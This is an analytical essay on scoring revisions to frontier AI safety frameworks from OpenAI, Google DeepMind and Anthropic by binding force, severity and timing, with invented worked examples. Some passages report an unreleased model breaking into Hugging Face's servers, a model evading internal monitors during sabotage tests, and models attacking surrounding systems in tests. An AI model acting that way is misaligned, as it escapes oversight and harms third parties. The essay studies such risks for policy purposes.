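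For anyone who fears runaway AI research, the most serious loss may be in AI self-improvement, which OpenAI appears to have promoted by making it a tracked category in its own right. Under version 1, a model reached the critical level for autonomy if it could do AI research by itself, for example by finding and confirming a way to halve the computing power needed for a given result. Under version 2, it must be a superhuman research scientist, or must have produced a new generation of models in a fifth of the time needed in 2024 and kept up that pace for several months. Mowshowitz calculates that at least three generations of models would pass before OpenAI could confirm the second condition, though he acknowledges that it is only a backstop to the first. A reader who weights domains by name would record a gain in the gravest category and weight it heavily, despite the higher threshold.

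Some changes aren't specific to one domain. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticized the new version for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which someone has trained further for a particular purpose. Such tests can reveal dangerous abilities in biology, hacking or any other area. The severity weight for dropping them is the total harm this adds across all areas, which a list of weights for individual domains doesn't include.

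### Google DeepMind adds what OpenAI dropped

On September 22, 2025, just over five months after OpenAI's revision, Google DeepMind made the opposite change in the same domain, announcing a new capability threshold for harmful manipulation (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behavior "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes contexts, in ways that could reasonably be expected to add harm on a severe scale. Before externally releasing a model that reaches the threshold, DeepMind must review a detailed argument that it has reduced the risk to a manageable level.

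OpenAI and DeepMind may agree about how harmful manipulation is, but DeepMind may think that a framework should cover gradual harm as well as sudden harm. DeepMind's definition refers to changes "over the course of interactions with the model", so it includes harm that builds up gradually. OpenAI's last criterion excludes gradual harm if people can remedy it.

The two companies' changes are also not exact opposites. OpenAI replaced testing before release with rules and monitoring after it, so the change adds only the harm that monitoring would miss or catch too late. DeepMind added a threshold and a review in an area it had already researched. If DeepMind's staff would have spotted a dangerously manipulative model anyway, the new threshold has less binding force, but its severity weight stays the same.

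Severity weights can easily decide the verdict on a revision as close as DeepMind's, in which Zhu counted 17 losses and 15 gains. If the manipulation threshold was one of the gains, a reader who counts it four times would find the new framework stronger, by 18 to 17. But she would have to weight the losses too. One of them loosened the definition of automated AI research, and a reader who fears that more than manipulation would find the new framework weaker by a wider margin than Zhu did.

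DeepMind and OpenAI also moved in opposite directions on lower risk levels. OpenAI removed its "low" and "medium" levels because they played no part in its decisions. Mowshowitz regretted this, since the scale had let outsiders track how close a model was to danger. In April 2026 DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" to catch less extreme risks sooner. Neither change carries much weight on its own, because an early warning prevents harm only if someone acts on it.

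### Nine decisions against nine

People also disagree about severity when they judge a company's whole record. In October 2026, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI criticized Anthropic for its response to the backlash against an AI bill it had drafted. Dario Amodei replied publicly two days later. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Amodei listed nine decisions that had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer.

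*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out Calvin's list, which also had nine items. Counting each item equally would give a tie, but Amodei argued that Anthropic's costly decisions "far outweigh" Calvin's list.

Several of Amodei's examples concern misuse. Anthropic's biological safeguards are so strict, he said, that biologists joke about them and rivals use them as a selling point against the company. Anthropic also had its Mythos-class models in February but held back their general release until June, when stronger safeguards against cyberattacks were ready. Much of Calvin's list concerns how fast Anthropic is building more powerful AI. It includes deals for $500 billion in computing power, heavy spending on automating AI research, and the removal of the commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally from version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy.

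Amodei replied that the computing deals and research spending were ordinary business, and defended the policy change as necessary flexibility. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled three other items better, including the draft bill. A reader who ranks loss of control far above misuse could accept all of Amodei's examples and still side with Calvin, because strict biological filters, though a real achievement, address the risk that reader considers less important.

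But ranking the two dangers wouldn't settle the argument, because Amodei chose his examples partly by how much Anthropic sacrificed. A sacrifice is good evidence that a company means what it says, and so bears on whether it will keep its other promises, but it is poor evidence of how severe a risk is. A company can give up a lot for a safeguard that averts little harm, or lose little by deleting a promise that averted a great deal. Amodei thinks the Mythos delay probably sacrificed much of a lead of several months. Weighting the delay by severity would require an estimate of how much damage attackers would have done with the models between February and June.

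The same applies to Calvin's list. Half a trillion dollars of computing power alarms anyone worried about the pace of AI, but its weight depends on how much sooner dangerous models arrive because of it and how much less prepared people are when they do.

### Borrowing weights from experts

A reader who doesn't trust her own ranking can turn to surveys. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's reasons and can revise their answers. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100% among five levels of harm between 2025 and 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

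The five risks with the highest average severity, if companies and governments take no additional measures, were these:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8% |
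| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9 to 18.1% |

The figures in the first column would make poor weights. Each score, according to MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, is an average of five harm levels, numbered 1 to 5 and weighted by their probabilities. The step from minor to substantial harm therefore counts as much as the step from severe to catastrophic. A risk certain to cause substantial harm (1 to 99 casualties) scores 3. A risk with equal chances of negligible harm (1) and catastrophe (5) also scores 3, though its expected toll would be over 500,000 deaths if the catastrophe took the form of deaths.

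Weighting by the mean severity column gives dangerous capabilities about 1% more weight than false information, while weighting by the chance of catastrophe column gives them 68% more.

The names of the domains also make it hard to choose a weight. For the persuasion category that OpenAI dropped, a reader could reasonably use any of three risks in the survey: dangerous capabilities, which include persuasion and manipulation; disinformation and influence; and false information, which covers misleading output that nobody intended. The survey doesn't establish which of these OpenAI's old safeguard would have reduced.

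The experts also disagreed widely about which risks worried them most. Saeri and colleagues asked each expert to pick three of the 24 risks, and the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of lists. Picking at random would have put each risk on 12.5%. Disinformation and influence came third, at 22.1%, slightly ahead of dangerous capabilities at 21.6%. On this evidence, neither OpenAI's decision to drop manipulation nor DeepMind's decision to add it goes against a settled expert view.

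Another result from the survey comes closer to measuring swings. The experts also estimated the chance of catastrophe if governments and companies took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. Their estimates fell by about 10 percentage points for dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, 9 for weapons and cyberattacks, and 8 for misalignment. Even with precautions, they put the chance of catastrophe from environmental harm at 12%, as high as for weapons and cyberattacks, but environmental harm was not among the risks with the largest falls. A domain can therefore be very dangerous even though the available safeguards reduce its risk comparatively little.

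These falls are only a rough guide to how much weight to give any single clause. They apply to a whole package of precautions, and the survey's description of that package was deliberately vague, so different experts may have imagined different policies.

Disagreement among experts can reverse a verdict, but only if the verdict is fairly close. Suppose a revision drops a safeguard that would halve the chance of catastrophe from false information and adds one that cuts the chance from dangerous capabilities by a third. Using the panel's average estimates, the loss is 6.4 percentage points (half of 12.8) and the gain is 7.2 (a third of 21.5), so the framework is stronger. If we instead use the top of the interval for false information and the bottom for dangerous capabilities, the loss is 9.1 points and the gain is 5.6, so the framework is weaker.

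If the new safeguard halved the risk it addresses and the lost one would have cut its risk by only a quarter, the same extreme figures would give a loss of 4.5 points and a gain of 8.5, and the verdict would not change. However, the intervals show only the uncertainty in the panel's average. Individual experts' estimates vary more widely, so a reader who relies on a single expert would probably see more reversals than these calculations suggest.

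### Should extinction come first?

Some people would avoid much of this arithmetic by giving absolute priority to risks of human extinction. On this view, a revision that lowers the chance of extinction even slightly is an improvement, whatever it does to lesser dangers. Those matter only when two versions carry the same risk of extinction.

The best argument for giving extinction special weight comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. He compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone, and argued that the difference between the last two is much greater than the difference between the first two. Survivors could rebuild, and generations of their descendants might follow for a very long time, whereas extinction would prevent all of those lives.

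Parfit's comparison supports giving extinction a very large weight, but it does not justify absolute priority. Suppose one safeguard lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that averts 8,000 expected deaths. Another safeguard lowers the chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people by ten percentage points, which averts 10,000. The second is slightly better if only people now alive count, but the first may be far better if future generations count too. Absolute priority would favor the first even if it lowered the chance of extinction by only one in a trillion. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who argued that reducing existential risk should come first, offered that principle as a rule of thumb, not an absolute rule.

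Absolute priority also makes the verdict depend on the figures people know least about. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a much stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The highest is 35 times the lowest, and even 800 million deaths would be far short of extinction. Nobody can reliably estimate how much one clause in a company's policy changes such a probability, and for many clauses it is hard to tell whether they raise or lower the risk.

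The rule also wouldn't sort domains as neatly as it seems to, because a lesser disaster can make extinction more likely. For instance, a cyberattack could start a war between nuclear powers, or manipulation could leave a government unable to respond to a dangerous AI. Once a reader counts these indirect effects, nearly every safeguard affects the risk of extinction to some degree, so she still has to compare how much each change raises or lowers that risk.

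The rule would also be easy to exploit. A developer could delete its filters against chemical weapons, its customer vetting and its security audits, and add one weak promise to study how AI might escape human control. The new framework would count as stronger if the promise reduced the chance of extinction even slightly more than the deletions raised it.

A defender could answer that finite weights have the opposite fault, because enough small gains can outweigh a grave loss. The worry is reasonable, and some people respond by giving certain losses a veto, which is a different rule from letting the smallest reduction in extinction risk outweigh everything else. But much of the worry comes from giving small gains too much weight. If a change in the chance of extinction is worth 10,000 times as much as a better-organized report, a developer would need more than 10,000 such reports to outweigh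 it.

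## Weighting by how soon a commitment could take effect

A commitment to act against a grave danger protects nobody if the developer deletes it before the danger arrives. Besides judging how binding a commitment is and how severe the harm it guards against is, a reader has to estimate whether it will still be in force when it is needed.

The timing weight is the probability that a commitment's trigger occurs before the developer removes the clause in a revision. It is close to 1 for a filter on a model already on sale, because the trigger has already occurred, and for a duty that recurs every few months, such as publishing a Risk Report. For a rule about models that nobody has built yet, the weight could be almost anywhere between 0 and 1.

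A rough estimate needs only two numbers. The trigger rate is how likely the trigger is to come in a given year, and the revision rate is how likely the developer is to remove the clause in that year. If both rates are constant and neither event affects the other, the odds that the trigger comes first are always the trigger rate to the revision rate. So:

*timing weight = trigger rate ÷ (trigger rate + revision rate)*

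Calculus gives the same answer. If the trigger rate is λ and the revision rate is μ, the probability density for a trigger at time t is λe^(−λt), and the chance that the clause has survived until then is e^(−μt). Integrating their product over all future times gives λ/(λ + μ).

Suppose a reader expects the trigger in two years and expects the clause to last one year before it is revised. If both rates are constant, each is one divided by the average wait, so the trigger rate is 0.5 a year and the revision rate is 1 a year. The timing weight is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 1), or one third, which means about a third of such clauses would still be in force when their triggers came. The clause will probably be revised before the trigger comes, but it still gets some weight because both dates are uncertain.

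| Expected wait for the trigger | Clause lasts 6 months | Clause lasts 1 year | Clause lasts 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 2 years | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 10 years | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.23 |

The revision rate should count only revisions that remove the clause. Anthropic replaced its policy eight times in 34 months, or about once every four months, but its general promise to pause survived in some form for 29 months. For a trigger expected in two years, the weight is 0.15 using the four-month figure and 0.55 using the 29-month figure.

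The formula's least realistic assumption is that the two events are independent. A developer has most reason to delete a clause when it is about to constrain what the developer can do. If a developer would delete the clause half the time on seeing the trigger approach, the weight in the worked case would fall from one third to one sixth.

The timing weight gives a clause less credit for preventing a future harm if the clause may be gone by then, but it counts the harm itself in full. Discounting, by contrast, counts a future harm for less than the same harm today. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a death in ten years counts as about 0.61 of a death now. If a law froze the clause forever, the revision rate would be zero and the timing weight would be 1, however distant the trigger. Discounting every possible trigger date continuously at the rate μ gives the same formula, λ/(λ + μ), but here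 μ is the rate at which a company changes its rules, which has no bearing on how much people in the future matter.

### Loosening only the future safeguards

Timing weights support a common defence of revisions like Anthropic's version 3.0, which kept the main safeguards on existing models and loosened those for more capable ones:

1. The revision leaves the safeguards on today's models in place.
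2. The loosened commitments apply only above a threshold that no model has reached.
3. No model is likely to reach it before the developer would have rewritten those commitments anyway.
4. If a model does get close, the developer can tighten the commitments again in time.

Conclusion: the revision costs little protection now.

Premise 1 is the easiest to check, and it is mostly true for version 3.0. Anthropic kept its filters and security at the ASL-3 level, but it dropped emergency drills and continuing tests of cyberattack abilities, neither of which depended on a future model.

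Premise 2 rests on the developer's judgement, though it sounds like a fact. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic was already finding it hard to rule out that a model had reached the lower of its two research thresholds.

Premise 4 requires the developer to see the trigger coming and to have time to respond. OpenAI failed to see one danger coming in July 2026, when one of its unreleased models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that OpenAI was not monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). For security, having time to respond is the harder condition to meet. If Karnofsky is right that protection against states would take longer to build than Anthropic is likely to have, the company could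 not restore the old security standard at the last minute.

The argument also relies on the unstated premise that a commitment has no effect until its trigger comes. Suppose the trigger is certain to come in 24 months, the clause is certain to disappear in 12, and the security it demands takes 18 months to build. The timing weight is then zero, but a developer that meant to comply would start work in month 6, so the clause would produce six months of security work before it disappeared.

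Premise 3 is a forecast, and Anthropic's own announcements soon tested it.

### Anthropic meets its research threshold

Anthropic loosened its commitments for automated AI research on February 24, 2026. It told investors on November 10, eight and a half months later, that it had met the threshold.

The finding appeared in the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, and Zinner traced the wording through three drafts. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had already happened once and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the third draft, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, and dropped a sentence stating that no current model exceeded it. Zinner found no separate announcement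 in Anthropic's newsroom.

A day before the third draft, Anthropic published a system card (a report on a model's abilities and safety) for Claude Mythos 5.2. The company judged that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". This judgment about one model is compatible with the statement in the prospectus, which concerns where the company expects its research to go.

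Anthropic had mixed incentives when it made this disclosure. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed a week later, the company planned to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion. Leaving out an important fact could have exposed it to lawsuits. But investors may like to hear that a company's research is speeding up, so the disclosure was not plainly against Anthropic's interest.

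#### How the threshold changed

Version 2.2 set the higher research threshold at double the average pace of progress from 2018 to 2024. By November, after the clarifications in versions 3.1 and 3.4, the policy gave two ways to meet the threshold. One was for a model to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic wrote in the system card that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to being able to do this.

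The other is a doubling in the pace of progress across models. Zinner sets out the conditions. Anthropic must compare the pace both with what it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also look likely to accelerate progress further.

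These conditions make the threshold harder to meet than a comparison with an average pace would. But the threshold is also met if Anthropic only expects the doubling, which makes it trigger sooner. Zinner gives a good reason for allowing this. By the time faster progress shows up in benchmark scores, the research behind it is already finished, so a company that waits for the scores will apply its safeguards late.

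Evidence from past progress suggested that Anthropic was close to the threshold. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR reviewed the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR thought Anthropic could plausibly have crossed the threshold by July 15, less than five months after the rewrite, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned against that view. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported on November 5 that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as a year before. The forecasts behind the November finding are harder to check because, according to METR, Anthropic's redactions kept it from sharing forecasts for future models.

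#### What the old and new policies require

| | Version 2.2, at the higher threshold | Policy in force in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security | At least enough to stop states from stealing the weights | Ambitious research on security; the old standard is a recommendation to the industry |
| Training comparable models | Barred until that security is in place, unless a rival's conduct opens the exception | No general bar; delay in two scenarios that depend on competitors |
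| Misalignment | A case that the risk is acceptable, due from the lower threshold | Systematic assessments, and a report on the risk whatever its level |

The current policy also contains a plan that addresses this threshold directly. Anthropic aims for an "eyes on everything" state, in which it records critical AI development work and uses AI to search the records for security threats and for suspicious behavior by staff or AI systems. This could be valuable. In the prospectus, Anthropic warned that it might lose track of parts of its own research as Claude did more of it, and pausing training or securing the weights better would not fix that problem.

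Version 2.2 might not have applied in full on November 10, because its duties attached to a model that had reached the threshold and Anthropic's finding was based on future models. On a strict reading, the security standard was not yet due, but Anthropic would have known that it soon would be and that a delay could put training at risk. The duty to make a case about misalignment would probably have applied already, because it began at the lower threshold. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had struggled to rule out that a weaker model had reached that threshold.

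One early trigger doesn't prove that a longer forecast was unreasonable. If triggers occur at a constant rate, someone who in February expected a two-year wait should have put the chance of a trigger within eight and a half months at 30%. Someone who expected a ten-year wait should have put it at 7%, and so has more reason to reconsider that forecast.

The old commitments might also have disappeared by November without the February rewrite. If they would have lasted one more year on average, the chance that they would have survived until November 10 was about 49%. In hindsight, a fair timing weight for what Anthropic removed was therefore about a half, whereas the ten-year forecaster would have used 0.09. Premise 3 was misleading in this case, and the revision gave up more than a defender relying on it would have estimated, although how much more also depends on whether Anthropic would have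 kept the old promises.

### OpenAI reaches its Critical threshold

In the section on Critical capabilities in its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. A reader who took this at face value and expected the update to replace the duties at the Critical level would have given those duties a timing weight near zero. If she had instead ignored the statement, used the 16 months that the first version lasted, and expected the trigger in three years, the formula would have given a weight of 16 ÷ (16 + 36), or 0.31.

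OpenAI designated Astra as Critical for cyberattacks on September 1, 2026, while the April 2025 version of its framework was still in force, so the trigger came before the revision.

| What the 2025 text required or allowed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | Paused Astra work that fell short of new controls and continued the rest |
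| Safeguards during development, whatever the plans for release | Isolated test environments, encrypted copies of the model, monitoring of all tool use, alignment tests before internal use |
| Safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk before release | Judged its safeguards sufficient and released Astra on September 3 |
| Lower safeguards if a rival releases a comparable system without them | Justified the release by its own safeguards, not by a rival's conduct |

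Under the last provision, OpenAI first had to confirm rigorously that the rival had released such a system. It could then lower its safeguards only if doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, if it announced the change publicly, and if it stayed more protective than the rival.

OpenAI's responses to the Critical clause are hard to separate from its responses to the Hugging Face break-in. The company paused some frontier training for two weeks after the break-in, before it had any finding about Astra. It held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, until August 28. The threshold most clearly affected monitoring, which OpenAI already required for training and tests in which its most capable models used tools. When it could not rule out the Critical level on August 7, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra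 with tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

OpenAI wrote the Critical standard while trying to meet it, since the 2025 text had left the details for later, and it judged the result itself. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. But in tests that tempted models to attack surrounding systems instead of solving a hard task, an earlier model tried this 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also accepted some disruption for customers. The safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber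 tools* (2026).

The episode is mixed evidence for premise 4. OpenAI tightened its safeguards within weeks, which suggests that a developer can still respond even if it starts late. But OpenAI acted under a clause that required it to halt, and just after a break-in that had alarmed it. If a developer had deleted the clause, only its alarm over the break-in would have prompted it to act.

#### The promised rewrite

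On August 18, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the work was under way because models were approaching or reaching thresholds that had been mostly hypothetical to the company in 2023.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, posted on September 28, OpenAI wrote that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. It also argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, describes its safeguards from research to release but is not a new framework.

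When the rewrite appears, any change in the duties for Critical cyber capabilities deserves full timing weight, because a model has already reached that level and its successors probably will too. OpenAI could not defend a looser duty there by saying it affects only the distant future. The same "halt" clause covers biological weapons and AI self-improvement, where the weight still depends on a forecast of when a model will reach the Critical level.

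### Moving the trigger

A revision can weaken safeguards without changing them, by making their trigger come later. Suppose a developer's clauses last a year on average, and it rewords a threshold so that the expected wait to reach it goes from two years to four. The timing weight of every safeguard tied to that threshold falls from one third to one fifth, so each loses 40% of its value. A count of changes would include only one weakened definition.

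Google DeepMind made two such edits to its threshold for automated AI research in September 2025. Zhu coded the loss of the "2x" example as a weakening, but it could make the threshold apply either sooner or later. A factor of 1.97, which METR calculated for Anthropic, falls short of 2 but is substantial by any ordinary standard, so the vaguer wording could apply sooner. But it also leaves more to DeepMind's discretion, and a company facing an expensive duty has a reason to decide that it hasn't reached the threshold. An outsider can dispute a calculation of 1.97 more easily than a judgement about what counts as substantial.

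The other edit more clearly delays the trigger, because it left out models that "can" speed up research but have not yet done so. DeepMind now has to wait for the acceleration to happen, while Anthropic could act on an expectation of it. OpenAI combines the two approaches at its Critical level for self-improvement, where either a leading indicator (a superhuman research agent) or a lagging one (sustained faster progress) is enough.

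The Tracked Capability Levels that DeepMind added in April 2026 set an earlier trigger instead. If clauses last a year, a commitment tied to a level six months away has a timing weight of two thirds, compared with one third for a level two years away. The early level also gives 18 months' warning of the later one, enough to build the security in the earlier example. OpenAI gives this reason for having a High level below Critical for self-improvement, saying it needs to have made significant progress on safety research and security by the time a model reaches High if they are to be ready in time. The value of DeepMind's new levels depends on what the company has to do when a model reaches one.

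### Rules for the worst cases

Critics can object that timing weights undervalue the rules for the most dangerous models. Those models will be the most capable ones, which will come last, so the rules written for them will tend to have the lowest weights. A developer could delete these rules one after another, each time adding a modest safeguard for current models, and a reader using timing weights might approve every trade.

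A distant rule can still count for more than a near-term one, because timing is only one of three weights, alongside severity and how binding the rule is. Suppose two rules are equally binding. The near-term rule covers a harm with a severity weight of 5 and has a timing weight of 0.9, which gives 4.5. The distant rule covers a harm with a severity weight of 100 and has a timing weight of 0.1, which gives 10, more than twice as much. Without the timing weight, the distant rule would count twenty times as much as the other, which would credit it with protection it will probably never provide.

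That reply works if the estimates are sound, but estimates for distant triggers are the least reliable. The formula also perversely favors a developer that often rewrites its rules. The developer's high revision rate gives its distant rules low weights, so deleting them counts as only a small loss. As with a promise that a developer has let weaken, a reader needs a second figure to judge whether the developer has kept its word. She can get it by setting the revision rate to zero, which treats the promise as if it would last as long as it was needed.

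A developer that wants its distant rules to count for more can make them harder to delete. If it promised a year's public notice before removing any clause, and kept that promise, the timing weight in the worked case would rise from 0.33 to 0.60. That case has a trigger expected in two years and a decision to delete expected in one. California's law requires much less, since it lets a developer publish a change up to 30 days after removing the old clause.

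## Combining the weights, and why the verdict reverses

A reader who has estimated binding force, severity and timing for every change still needs a rule for combining them. The simplest rule is to multiply the three weights for each change, then add up the changes, with gains counting as positive and losses as negative:

*net change = sum of (±1 × b × s × t)*

Here b is binding force, s is the severity weight and t is the timing weight. The revision made the framework stronger if the total is above zero and weaker if it is below zero.

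Multiplication is the right way to combine the three weights because a commitment that scores zero on any of them averts no harm, however high the other two are. The product is the expected harm the commitment averts.

### One revision, eight totals

Suppose a developer makes five changes at once. It promises regular public risk reports and begins monitoring how its models are used inside the company. It also drops a clause that would pause training, a promise of top-level security for model weights, and one minor risk domain. The numbers below are invented, though the pattern resembles that of Anthropic's version 3.0.

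| Change | b | s | t | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain: public risk reports | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | +0.90 |
| Gain: monitoring of internal use | 0.8 | 2 | 1 | +1.60 |
| Loss: pause clause | 0.3 | 10 | 0.5 | −1.50 |
| Loss: top-level weight security | 0.5 | 5 | 0.4 | −1.00 |
| Loss: minor risk domain | 0.6 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.06 |
| Total | | | | −0.06 |

So the framework got slightly weaker. Many readers would not use all three weights, and some will never have thought about one of them. Leaving a weight out is the same as setting it to 1 for every change. Each weight can be used or left out, so there are eight ways to score the revision.

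| Weights used | Gains | Losses | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | −1 | Weaker |
| b | 1.7 | 1.4 | +0.3 | **Stronger** |
| s | 3 | 16 | −13 | Weaker |
| t | 2 | 1 | +1 | **Stronger** |
| b and t | 1.7 | 0.41 | +1.29 | **Stronger** |
| b and s | 2.5 | 6.1 | −3.6 | Weaker |
| s and t | 3 | 7.1 | −4.1 | Weaker |
| b, s and t | 2.5 | 2.56 | −0.06 | Weaker |

The eight rows measure different things, so the five-to-three count in favor of "weaker" shouldn't decide the verdict. Weighting by severity alone treats every promise as if it will be kept, which comes close to measuring whether the text requires less. Weighting by binding force and severity, without timing, tests whether the developer has honored its promises to the people who relied on them. Only the last row estimates the change in expected harm.

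A critic who called this revision a serious retreat from what the developer had promised (−3.6) would therefore be right, and so would a defender who replied that it made almost no difference to anyone's safety (−0.06).

### What the sum takes for granted

The first assumption is that severities share a common scale, so that a severity of 10 means ten times as much harm as a severity of 1, whatever the kind of harm. If a reader agrees about which harms are worse but rates them from 1 to 4, she might give the pause clause 4, weight security 3, monitoring 2, and the other two changes 1. The losses then come to 0.60 + 0.60 + 0.06 = 1.26 and the gains are still 2.5, so the total is +1.24. Her verdict is the opposite, even though she ranked the harms in the same order. This mistake is easy to make because such rating scales are common in surveys and rubrics.

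The sum also treats the changes as independent, so monitoring is worth the same whether or not the pause clause survives. According to the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building indices that rank countries, a sum is valid only if the trade-off between any two items doesn't depend on the rest. The OECD calls this a very strong condition.

Finally, in a sum, a gain in any area can offset a loss in any other. In the example, monitoring contributes 1.60 and the pause clause 1.50, so the developer could delete the pause clause, start monitoring, and end up with a slightly higher total. Anyone who finds that trade unacceptable has to change the severity weights or reject the sum.

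People often resist this because they think of weights as measures of importance, when in a sum they are rates of exchange. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, point out that the ratio of two weights fixes how much of one item makes up for losing a unit of the other. A reader who gives the pause clause a severity of 10 and monitoring a severity of 2 may only mean that the first is "much more important", but she has agreed to trade one unit of the pause clause for five of monitoring whenever the two are equally binding and equally timely.

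Adding up scores without choosing weights gives every criterion equal weight, which the OECD notes is still a weighting. A one-point gain on any criterion then offsets a one-point loss on any other.

### How little it takes to reverse the verdict

With all three weights in use, the total depends on the pause clause's timing weight as follows:

*0.90 + 1.60 − (0.3 × 10 × t) − 1.00 − 0.06 = 1.44 − 3t*

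This is zero when t = 1.44 ÷ 3 = 0.48. The framework is stronger if t is below 0.48 and weaker if t is above it. The estimate in the table was 0.50.

If the clause would have lasted a year on average, a timing weight of 0.50 corresponds to an expected wait of 12 months for the trigger, and 0.48 corresponds to 13 months. Two readers who agree about everything else would therefore reach opposite verdicts if one expected dangerous models a month later than the other.

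A reader who expects the trigger in ten years would use 0.09 and get a total of +1.17. If the trigger then came while the old clause would still have been in force, the correct figure in hindsight would be 1, and the total would be −1.56. Even if the text stays the same, the verdict on a revision can therefore change a good deal after publication when events differ from forecasts.

The same calculation works for every other estimate, and the table below changes them one at a time. The ranges are again invented, but they are no wider than the disagreements over real revisions.

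| Estimate | Value used | Break-even | Plausible range | Total across the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause clause, severity | 10 | 9.6 | 5 to 20 | +0.69 to −1.56 |
| Pause clause, binding force | 0.3 | 0.288 | 0.1 to 0.5 | +0.94 to −1.06 |
| Pause clause, timing | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.2 to 0.8 | +0.84 to −0.96 |
| Weight security, timing | 0.4 | 0.376 | 0.2 to 0.6 | +0.44 to −0.56 |
| Monitoring, binding force | 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.6 to 0.9 | −0.46 to +0.14 |
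| Risk reports, binding force | 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.8 to 1.0 | −0.16 to +0.04 |
| Minor domain, severity | 1 | 0 | 0.5 to 2 | −0.03 to −0.12 |

Changing just one estimate can reverse the verdict for six of the seven estimates. The exception is the severity of the minor domain, but leaving that domain out entirely brings the total to exactly zero, which would make the revision seem neither stronger nor weaker overall.

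The table shows better than the weights do which disagreements affect the total most. Risk reports contribute 0.90 and weight security contributes 1.00, so they count about the same. But people can disagree only slightly about whether a company will publish a report it has promised, which moves the total by 0.2, while disagreement about when the security promise would have mattered moves it by 1.0. Further work on the pause clause would improve the verdict most.

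Paruolo and colleagues found the same gap between weight and influence in well-known indices. They imagine a university dean who scores staff on publications, teaching and administration, and gives each a weight of one third. If the publication scores have seven times the variance of each of the others, they account for 78% of the variance in the overall scores.

Their real examples include the 2009 Human Development Index, which gave its four components weights from 11% to 33%, yet all four had roughly equal influence on countries' scores. Countries that did well on one component usually did well on the rest, which made the weights "little more than cosmetic". In most of the indices they studied, no set of positive weights could have given the components their intended relative influence. So if a reader gives pauses half the weight in her verdict, they may not have half the influence on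 it.

### Why gains and losses so often come out close

The invented numbers were chosen to produce a close result, but real revisions tend to be close too. In the example, the two large losses are severe, distant and loosely worded, while the gains are mild, immediate and binding. Weighting by severity therefore makes the losses count for more relative to the gains, and weighting by binding force and timing makes them count for less.

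The ratio of losses to gains is 1.5 when every change counts equally. Weighting by severity alone raises it to 5.3, weighting by binding force alone lowers it to 0.8, and weighting by timing alone lowers it to 0.5. With all three weights, the ratio is 1.02 because their effects nearly cancel out. The verdict then depends on a small difference between two much larger amounts. It is wrong if the reader has underestimated the gains by 2% and overestimated the losses by 2%, and nobody can estimate binding force that precisely.

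The verdict would not reverse if the grave losses were also firm and imminent. If all three lost commitments had a binding force of 0.9 and a timing weight of 1, all eight ways of scoring the revision would give "weaker", with totals from −1 to −13.

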